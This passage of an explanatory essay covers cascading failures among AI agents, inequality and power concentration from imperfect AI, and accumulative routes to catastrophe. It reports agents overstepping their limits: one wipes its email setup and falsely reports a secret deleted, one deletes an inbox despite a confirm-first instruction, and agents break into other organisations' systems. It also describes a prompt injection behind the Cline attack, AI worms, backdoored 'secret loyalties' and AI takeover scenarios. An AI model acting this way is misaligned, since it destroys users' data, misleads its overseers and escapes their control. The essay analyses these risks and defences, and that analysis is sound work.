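At R = 0.5 the total averages 2 failures, and at R = 0.9 it averages 10. At R = 1 most cascades still stay small, but a few grow so large that the average has no finite limit. In practice, the number of connected systems limits the total. When R is above 1, a cascade that survives its first few steps tends to keep growing until few vulnerable systems remain.

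As R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, rises toward 1, the average total number of failures grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure to the average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. An economy could therefore link its systems more closely for years with little visible harm, until one more small step made failures spread much further.

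R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is roughly the number of systems that depend on a failed one multiplied by the chance that each of them fails before anyone steps in. With ten dependent systems and a 9% chance for each, R is 0.9. If faster automation leaves people less time to step in and the chance rises to 12%, R becomes 1.2. A shared fault adds to the damage by starting many cascades at once. Ten initial failures at R = 0.9 lead to about 100 in total.

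The formula assumes that each failure acts separately and that R stays the same. In a real network, two failures may hit the same neighbour, which makes the total smaller than the formula predicts. They may also overload a neighbour that could have coped with either one alone, which makes the total larger.

Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" describes systems in which such chains are hard to prevent. Accidents are "normal", meaning unavoidable though not necessarily frequent, only when a system meets two conditions. It must be interactively complex, meaning that its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It must also be tightly coupled, with little spare time, stock or capacity to absorb a fault. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed, and the operators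 cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Perrow classes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, which makes its failures easier to foresee, and a university as complex but loosely coupled, which usually gives its staff time to correct mistakes.

Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complex systems are better managed by people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems are better managed by strict central control, because there is no time to improvise. Networks of AI agents could easily be both complex and tightly coupled, since their behaviour is hard to predict and they can act within seconds. But the theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and it is hard to refute, because a system that has had no accidents may still have one later.

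### The "Great Agentic Cascade" of July 2028

The most detailed story of an AI cascade is fictional. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Lichfield, Bloomberg, 24 November 2025) describes a cascade that kills hundreds of people and wipes trillions of dollars off stock markets over a few days in July 2028.

| Link in the story | Precedent |
|---|---|
| A minor bug hits a provider that manages traffic for many of the largest internet services | Yes: the internet outages of October and November 2025 |
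| Companies' AI agents automatically start up servers at other cloud firms | Partial: ordinary software already switches to backup servers |
| AI agents at those firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones | Partial: safeguards on commercial AI models mistook Hugging Face's investigators for attackers in July 2026 |
| Other companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' AI agents impose rolling blackouts | No clear precedent |
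| Millions of self-driving cars that rely on the cloud pull over and block ambulances and fire engines | None on this scale |
| Small investors' AI agents trade on the turmoil until the authorities close all markets | Yes: the flash crash of 2010 |

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 crash, a market collapse that lasted 15 minutes. So the story has good precedents for its beginning and its end. The steps from cloud computing to electricity and then to roads have the least support. The jump in electricity demand is especially doubtful, because moving work from one set of servers to another need not raise total demand by much.

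A long chain is also less likely than any one of its links. If each of the five links after the bug had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the bug would lead to the whole sequence only about 3% of the time. Lichfield accepts that experts could quibble with the details, but he is concerned about the number of different ways agents might interact. Many unlikely routes could together make some cascade fairly likely. Estimating that likelihood requires knowing how many routes exist and how probable each is, which a single story doesn't show.

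No agent in the story malfunctions after the first bug. Each does roughly what its owner wanted, so testing the agents one at a time might have found nothing wrong. Lichfield draws on the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which lists failure to coordinate, conflict, and collusion as three ways groups of agents can fail. The July 2028 cascade is mostly a failure to coordinate. It ends when technicians restore order, so by itself it would not be an existential catastrophe.

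Real outages can also look like a cascade without being one. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026. The US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at JPMorgan and a network capacity shortage at Microsoft.

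### What agents have done so far

Researchers have begun to test how real agents fail when they deal with many people and with one another. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents in February 2026 using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model run continuously and act on its owner's behalf. Four agents ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could send email, use a chat server, run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

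The team documented 11 cases of failure. A researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after checking with the researcher, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The same agent gave another researcher a list of 124 email records, mostly from messages that had nothing to do with him. A different agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email containing it.

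In one failure, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages. By the researchers' own account, the agents did so for about an hour before stopping by themselves, and one set up a task to check for new messages indefinitely. A press article reposted by SoylentNews instead says the exchange lasted at least nine days. The abstract of *Agents of Chaos* also lists unsafe practices passing from one agent to another.

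The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often they do. The researchers ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the tools that let them act unprompted. In the email and looping cases, the damage fell mainly on the agents' owners, so these failures could have started a cascade but did not.

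The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report in January 2026, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, says this happened on about 4,000 computers before anyone detected the attack, and that the attacker seems to have given the installed agents nothing to do.

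The Cline attack was a shared fault that reached thousands of victims in one step, when they installed an update from the same supplier. There is no sign that the affected computers went on to infect others, so its R after that step was near zero. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so its R can be well above zero, as the Morris worm's was in 1988. In March 2026, Lemmer-Webber predicted that the first worm built on an AI agent was months away and would be harder to detect than older worms because it could change its methods with each attack.

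By June, researchers had shown that an AI-driven worm could spread without any central control for defenders to shut down (Schneier on Security, 2026). That summer, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In the Hugging Face intrusion, some 1,200 agents coordinated their actions, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable group of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Whether that happens depends heavily on how well defences hold up.

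### What limits the spread

Running several different models is the most obvious defence against a shared fault. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. This time, AI coding agents running a variety of models wrote 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

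Varying the models still helped. A single version failed an average of 387 times. When the researchers combined the versions in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average fell by about two-thirds, to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. If the errors had been fully independent, voting would have cut the average to less than one.

Other tests also found a limited benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 12 models on 224 programming problems, in which majority voting among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Begin and colleagues found that ten agents were worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and about 2.2 when the agents came from a mix of model families. Buying from several companies does not guarantee even this much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across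 Language Models* (2026) describes company and design labels as weak proxies for independence, and recommends measuring how models behave. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that using different models does not help if they all rely on the same bad information. For example, several AI models reading one faulty weather feed could all agree on the wrong forecast.

Circuit breakers, which halt activity when it passes a set limit, reduce R by cutting the links between systems. The two agents that kept replying to each other had no such limit. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic pause stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied and began to recover, according to the American regulators who investigated, but many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them. China introduced a market-wide breaker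 in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. A breaker can therefore stop a cascade or speed one up, depending on how people or agents behave as the limit approaches.

Human checkpoints work only if people have enough time to use them. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a report that American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output. The military noticed the error and called off the operation at the last moment. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An agent may not follow an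 instruction to ask first, so a checkpoint is much stronger if the software around the agent blocks the action until a person approves it.

Patching security flaws quickly lowers R by leaving fewer machines for a worm to infect, and it can stop an outbreak even if some machines stay unpatched. If each infected machine would infect three others and owners patch 70% of machines, R falls from 3 to 0.9 and the outbreak should die out. At 60%, R would be 1.2 and the worm could keep spreading. The destructive worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, because many owners had not installed the update. AI makes it harder to patch in time by finding new flaws faster. According to Big Technology, security workers called October 2026 "Black October" because AI-detected flaws appeared faster than many of them could patch.

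## How imperfect AI can give some groups lasting advantage

The electricity companies in the hypothetical blackout ran short of power along with their customers, so they had a reason to fix their forecasts. Other owners of imperfect AI have no such reason, because their systems work well enough for them and the errors harm other people.

### Why a poor tool can serve its owner well

Suppose a government wants to find the 1,000 organisers of a banned movement among 10 million people. It runs an AI system on everyone's messages and travel records. The system flags 90% of the organisers and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else:

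0.9 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 900 + 99,990 = 100,890 people

Fewer than 1% of the people on the list are organisers, so the system is almost useless for deciding who is guilty, but the police can still use it to decide whom to watch. They now have to look into about 100,900 people instead of 10 million, though they will miss 100 organisers. Even if the system wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, the list would cover only about a twentieth of the population.

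If checking each name costs $50, the government spends about $5 million, or $5,600 for each organiser it finds. That doesn't include the harm to the other 99,990 people, who may be questioned, lose a job or miss a flight. The government bears almost none of this harm, and it may gain from its errors, because people who know the police may visit them over a harmless message will send fewer messages.

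Checking the list with a second system that has the same error rates could cut it to about 1,810 names, 45% of them organisers, if the two systems' mistakes were independent. But systems trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and the government would have to care enough about innocent people to pay for the extra check.

The numbers are invented, but the technology exists. Bales notes that facial recognition allows video surveillance on a scale that was once impossible, and that AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts. States could use this information to identify protesters or enforce repressive laws.

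### Errors that fall on people who cannot easily contest them

The Australian and Dutch governments both used crude automated systems to accuse large numbers of people who had little chance to respond. Neither system was anything like today's AI models, and in both cases the software was only part of the cause. The two scandals are still useful evidence because years of inquiries have established much about who was harmed by the errors.

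Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme spread a yearly total evenly across the year. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next six. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no income. It could then bill her for benefits she was entitled to. Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages but goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits.

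The system shifted the burden of proof for these debts from the welfare agency to the recipient, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. For some periods the letters gave no phone number and did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. To disprove a debt, recipients had to find old payslips and bank statements and submit them online.

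The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people, Australia's prime minister said at the press conference on the inquiry's report (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after being pursued under the scheme, and knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters.

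Robodebt also lost the government money. The news agency AAP reports that the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved only A$406 million. It cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, bringing the loss to more than A$1 billion. About 125,000 people will share that money, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, an average of around A$3,800 each. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

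Robodebt shows how long a flawed system can last when the people it harms have little power, though it does not show a government gaining a lasting advantage from one. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but it ran for almost three more years. The head of the inquiry, Catherine Holmes, found that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other watchdogs had done nothing to hinder it. One reason is that officials had misled them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. The commission ruled out referring them for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Taxpayers paid to put things right years later,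 so anyone who wanted savings in the next budget had little reason to check whether the debts were real.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its automated risk assessment treated a non-Dutch nationality as grounds for suspicion, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its use of such data, according to *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*. Accused parents lost their benefit at once, had to repay in a lump sum everything they had received in earlier years, and had almost no way to appeal, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). Some also had children taken into care, and the government offered these parents extra help in 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered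 to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023).

The algorithm helped choose the suspects, but the harsh repayment rules ruined them. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry also blamed politicians and the press for whipping up concern about fraud. With milder rules and a working appeals process, the same faulty algorithm would have caused far less harm.

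Compensating victims has been expensive and inaccurate. The Dutch government has budgeted €11.3 billion, according to a document from the upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2026). About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000. The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, according to the official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen. But at least 20,000 of the parents who received money were not victims, according to sources who spoke to the newspaper NRC. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises their claims. The same sources said the finance ministry paid these parents at least €30,000 each despite warnings from officials.

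Courts, journalists and parliaments eventually exposed both scandals and forced the governments to pay. A government that controlled all three could have kept collecting the money.

### Gains to owners and higher earners

Imperfect AI can shift a firm's income from workers to owners. Suppose a firm takes in $10 million a year, pays $6 million in wages and leaves $4 million for its owners. It then spends $0.5 million a year on AI systems and cuts its wage bill by $2 million. Wages fall from 60% of revenue to 40%, and the owners' share rises from 40% to 55%. Customers will get part of the gain if competitors do the same and prices fall, but the owners will keep most of it if the firm has few competitors.

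Bales describes this shift from labour to capital as one of several ways AI could widen inequality. People own capital very unequally, so incomes become more unequal when owners receive a larger share. AI could also widen the gap between workers, either by taking over tasks that lower-paid people do or by making higher-paid people more productive. Poorer countries could suffer most, since many depend on selling labour.

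However, cheaper production can raise demand for tasks that AI can't do, and new technology creates new jobs, just as computers created jobs in IT support. Bales accepts that these effects might outweigh workers' losses in the long run, although they could still face years of lower pay or unemployment while they learn new skills.

Imperfect AI may be worse for the workers it replaces than very good AI, because it saves less money that could help create new jobs. If a firm replaces $2 million of wages with systems that cost $1.9 million to buy, run and correct, its staff lose as much as they would if the systems were much cheaper. But only $0.1 million is left to lower prices, raise profits or pay for new work elsewhere. Economists sometimes call this "so-so" automation, which displaces people but makes the economy barely more productive.

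Job totals alone can't show whether AI is having these effects. If office employment fell while firms were adopting AI, higher interest rates or a correction after a hiring boom might also explain it, and nobody records why a vacancy never opened. A fall in call-centre jobs in one country could reflect companies moving work to countries with lower costs, as they did long before chatbots. Researchers would get better evidence by comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI. To show that AI is moving income to owners, they would also need to find profits rising and wages falling in the firms that use it most.

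### Unequal access to models and computing power

In November 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model and is open to applications from organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research. The arrangement has an obvious purpose, since the same skills can help a defender or an attacker, but it also lets one company decide which hospitals, firms and researchers get the more useful version.

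Companies also have models that no customer can use, such as the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies could acquire abilities that used to belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that apply to states. Outsiders have difficulty measuring the gap between the models a company has and the ones it sells. The public learned about the prototype because it had broken into another company.

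Access to computing power, or compute, matters too, and imperfect AI makes it matter more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in a piece of software each time it tries, and its owner can easily check whether a flaw is real. Someone who can afford one try succeeds 10% of the time. Someone who can afford 50 independent tries succeeds more than 99% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

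When an AI model sometimes fails at a task, a group with more compute can run it many times and pick out a successful attempt. This in effect gives the group a much better model than a group with the same model and less compute. If the model succeeded every time, the extra compute wouldn't help with that task, although the group could do more tasks at once. The advantage is largest where attempts are easy to check, as in hacking or mathematics. It is smaller for tasks like business planning, where results are hard to check and 50 unverified plans are not much better than one.

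In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes how compute inequality could arise. In one of his scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the construction of data centres. Compute becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist attack using AI then frightens the US government into keeping all new models from the public, so only the AI companies and the national security agencies can use the best ones. Nobody in this scenario is trying to seize power. Barak emphasises that it is one scenario among many, but the steps up to the attack require no AI more advanced than today's.

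Countries also differ in their access to AI. Bales observes that AI investment and the development of advanced models are concentrated in a handful of countries. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the strongest AI available to many parties. However, wider access also gives more people dangerous abilities.

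### Governing without people who might refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and any of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Suppose an illegal operation needs N officials, and each one independently has a probability q of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is:

(1 − q)^N

If each official has a 1% chance of exposing a secret operation, an operation with 500 officials stays secret less than 1% of the time. If AI does most of the work and only 20 officials remain, it stays secret about 82% of the time. The AI system can make many mistakes and still give the ruler this benefit, which comes from having fewer people who could expose the operation. The calculation probably exaggerates how well large numbers of officials protect against secret operations, because real officials don't act independently and a frightened civil service may stay silent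 whatever its size.

Barak makes the same point by imagining a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the American tax authority). If a government told these AI agents to pursue its political opponents, they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. He adds that American law does not account for what AI makes possible, such as identifying anonymous people or making high-stakes decisions in bulk. The executive branch has also adopted AI faster than Congress and the courts, which are supposed to check its power.

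The two benefits scandals suggest that human officials are a weaker safeguard than this argument implies. Dutch tax staff raised concerns, but colleagues shouted them down or ignored them. In Australia, a frontline worker took her objections to Robodebt to the head of her department, but the scheme continued. Her knowledge was useful later, when she testified to the inquiry about what she had told her superiors. With fewer staff involved, a scheme like Robodebt might have lasted just as long, and investigators would have had fewer witnesses.

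Barak would rather give powerful AI to the bodies that oversee governments, and to journalists and the public, than rely on AI systems that refuse to take part in abuses of power. An AI system often sees too little of the wider situation to know whether an order is part of a power grab, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours. Barak also thinks it would be undemocratic for AI companies to design systems that leak government secrets when the systems judge it right. An AI monitor used for oversight could read every document in an archive, so officials could not hide wrongdoing in a large volume of paperwork. Its makers could also erase its memory afterwards, which might allow it to see more secret material than a human inspector could.

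This remedy would have helped with only part of Robodebt. An AI monitor might have spotted in 2015 that income averaging could not establish what people earned in a given fortnight. But lawyers and welfare groups repeatedly pointed out the problem, and ministers dismissed or ignored them for more than four years. Oversight bodies need the power to stop a scheme as well as the ability to detect its faults.

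### AI-enabled coups

Losing human officials matters most when someone tries to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A traditional coup needs soldiers, officials and other supporters, and it fails if too many of them refuse to cooperate. The paper describes three ways AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

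Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

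The argument is about AI that is more capable than people across a broad range of work, but some of the steps could begin much earlier, as the table shows.

| Step | What imperfect AI could do | What needs advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replace people who might refuse | Sort cases, watch suspects and write reports | Replace most soldiers and commanders |
| Hide a loyalty in a system that others use | Respond to a fixed trigger that its developer trained into it | Recognise a good moment without a trigger, and conceal its aim until then |
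| Keep strong abilities within a small group | Give the group a head start of some months | Give the group an advantage that nobody else can counter |
| Seize control | Help a leader to weaken courts and elections gradually | Defeat or bypass an army with few human helpers |
| Hold on to power | Monitor opponents and produce propaganda | Run the economy and the army without public cooperation |

Imperfect AI is much better suited to the slow steps than to a sudden coup. The surveillance system in the earlier example was useful even though more than 99% of the people it flagged were innocent, because the police could check the list and try again. Coup plotters usually get one chance, and small failure rates add up over a long plan. Failure could mean prison or death, so unreliable AI should deter most of them.

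*AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that a company could gain power over a government without seeking it, if the government came to depend on that one company's AI for critical operations. This dependence could grow even if the AI is imperfect, since a government may keep a flawed supplier when it has no other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would address both dependence and secret loyalties.

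A plotter who had got rid of human supporters would also have nobody left to monitor the AI systems. If those systems turned out to be misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves, so an attempted takeover by people could make a takeover by AI easier.

### How a lead could become permanent

These advantages may not last, since many firms and countries have led in a technology and then lost their lead. An early lead in AI would last longer if it reinforced itself, for example if profits paid for more compute, which improved the models and brought in more profit. Suppose one country's AI industry is twice the size of another's and grows by 50% a year, while the other grows by 30%. After five years, the larger industry would be about four times the size of the smaller one. If both grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at two, and if the smaller country could cheaply copy the larger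 one's models, it could catch up.

The leader may also gain the means to protect its position. Bales suggests that disinformation and weakened institutions could make it harder to enforce laws against monopolies, while surveillance and autonomous weapons could give autocrats unprecedented power. Those with the best access to AI would then gain more power and use it to keep control. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that dictators have always depended on supporters whose loyalty might waver, whereas AI supporters could remain loyal. A regime that relied on them could outlast any earlier dictatorship. But a regime can't rely on AI supporters until AI can do most of what its human supporters do, which requires advanced AI.

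There are three reasons to doubt that any group's advantage would be permanent. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best commercial ones. More than a billion people use AI, and nearly a billion use ChatGPT, by Barak's count. In democracies, most of the people who might lose out can vote.

A delay of some months matters little for office work, because an older model can still do the tasks it did when it was new. It could matter a lot in hacking, because whoever finds a flaw first can use it before anyone has repaired it. Open-weight models also limit the lead only while their makers keep releasing them. The best ones are Chinese, and in Barak's scenario China stops releasing them once it decides that it is in a race. The true gap is larger than the public one because companies have unreleased models, but outsiders do not know how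 much larger.

The number of users is weaker evidence that power is widely shared. People who use a chatbot get help with their work, but they don't share in the company's profits or have any say in its decisions, and the company can raise the price or withdraw the service. Wide use does make it harder for a small group to have abilities nobody else knows about. It also gives journalists, opposition parties and courts some of the same tools the government has.

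The strongest reply on wealth is Barak's argument about voters. Some people fear a "permanent underclass", in which AI makes human labour worthless and people who don't already own capital can never acquire it. Many economists doubt that this is plausible, and Barak argues that it could not last in a democracy anyway. Neither main American party has many principled believers in leaving everything to the market, and fear or dislike of AI unites voters on both sides. If AI caused widespread economic pain, the government would have to respond, and growth from AI would help to pay for it. He expects much better policy if governments prepare it in advance instead of reacting to a backlash.

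The argument works best when the losers are a majority. Robodebt pursued about 2% of Australians, and it survived for years in a democracy. An AI system that harms a small, unpopular group could also last a long time, but one that put half the electorate out of work probably could not.

Barak's argument also depends on democracy surviving, and he takes seriously the possibility that it won't. If the owners of AI could weaken elections first, voters would lose the power to redistribute just when they needed it. So redistribution is likely if mass job losses come while elections still work, but much less likely if surveillance and loyal AI officials come first.

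Voters can also only claim a share of profits that their own government can tax. If chatbots replaced call-centre workers in Manila, much of the profit would go to companies in the United States. American voters could demand a share, but Filipino voters would have far less leverage. Barak writes mainly about the United States, and his argument is weakest for countries that lose the jobs without hosting the companies that profit.

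## How separate harms could add up to a catastrophe

A country can usually recover from a long blackout or a wave of layoffs, but it might not if each new harm arrived before it had repaired the damage from the last. The philosophers Kasirzadeh and Bales and the computer scientist Barak have each described how harms that a society could survive separately might together lead to a catastrophe.

### The accumulative hypothesis

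According to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI can come from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

To explain how small disruptions could have such large effects, she borrows from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. She describes four stages:

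1. Perturbation: something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the effects travel to connected systems, as when one failed power station overloads others on the grid.
3. Cascade: the effects grow as they spread, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the damage circles back to where it began.
4. Critical transition: beyond some threshold, a small further disturbance abruptly changes the whole system, as when glass shatters under rising pressure.

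She applies these stages to the economy, politics and the armed forces, each of which affects the others. Some of the damage can also reinforce itself. If a government watches its citizens more closely, they may resist, and the government may respond with more surveillance, weakening democracy each time.

Kasirzadeh contrasts an accumulative pathway to catastrophe with a decisive one. In the decisive pathway, a single superintelligence starts the damage, can reach every part of society, and becomes harder to stop as it acquires resources. In the accumulative pathway, many AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society. These disruptions interact, and society slowly loses its ability to correct them, perhaps with partial recoveries.

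Her main illustration, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

| Harm | The world in 2040 | Part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Old divisions turn into unrest and hinder efforts to restore order |
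| Insecurity | Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to engineer pathogens | A cyberattack causes the blackouts |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Mass surveillance is common in democracies as well as dictatorships | Low trust adds to the general breakdown |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Unstable markets crash |
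| Rights infringement | People censor themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny | Adds to the general breakdown |

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, financial markets crash, and riots break out. Faults in AI systems that were minor in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which some fighters may use AI weapons without legal limits. The story ends before any irreversible collapse, though Kasirzadeh presents that as a real possibility at this point.

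### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. Bales asks whether AI could cause one in a world that still resembles today's. He makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many people and institutions hold power, and no single actor can ignore united opposition from the rest of the world.
- AI speeds up social change, but people can still keep up, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
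- AI agents become common, but none has a limitless goal like that of the hypothetical "paperclip maximiser", which conquers the world to get materials for more paperclips.

He also assumes that AI quickly becomes more capable and more widespread, so his model goes well beyond today's systems. The assumptions rule out a sudden takeover by a superintelligence at the start, but they don't restrict how a polycrisis could end, and he drops some of them when he discusses the outcomes.

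His argument has three parts. HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

INTERACTION is the least obvious of these claims, but a simple example shows how it could be true. Suppose a government's emergency teams can handle 100 serious incidents a month. They could handle 70 caused by cyberattacks or 60 caused by AI accidents, but if both happened in the same month, 30 of the 130 incidents would go unattended.

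Exhausted capacity is one of four ways in which Bales thinks some AI harms could leave society less able to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a population that already feels alienated.
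- Responding to harms could exhaust governments and public services. Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks, and repeated disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people lose the will to respond.
- Wealth could protect elites from the damage. Someone who can pay for a private hospital has less reason to care when an accident shuts a public one, and elites hold much of the power to act.
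- Disinformation could leave people believing false things or distrusting accurate sources, which would make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Feedback could make these effects worse. Disinformation might disrupt the economy and raise unemployment, and unemployed people might feel alienated and become more receptive to disinformation.

Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. One is extreme concentration of power, in which totalitarian states, monopolies or a few countries gain control and keep it. Most people might suffer, and even if they didn't, humanity could lose the chance of a much better future.

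In systemic loss of control, AI comes to make most of the important decisions without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to those that accept. The systems compete on behalf of narrow groups and pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of harder ones, such as wellbeing. Bales admits that much of this already happens without AI, but he expects AI to make it worse by acting on a larger scale and by making society depend less on what people want. Anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind, and people might no longer have the skills to take over.

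The last possibility is a takeover by AI agents, which would be easier in a damaged society. Bales adds that concentrated power may be easier to seize, because one successful strike can capture most of it. He cites the idea that the Spanish were able to conquer large parts of South America partly because power was more concentrated there than in North America.

A polycrisis weakens governments, but a totalitarian state needs a strong one, so these outcomes seem to require opposite conditions. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that weakness could come first and make it easier for an authoritarian leader to stage a coup and then build a strong state. This makes the model consistent but adds another step, for which the model includes little evidence.

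### The "hot mess"

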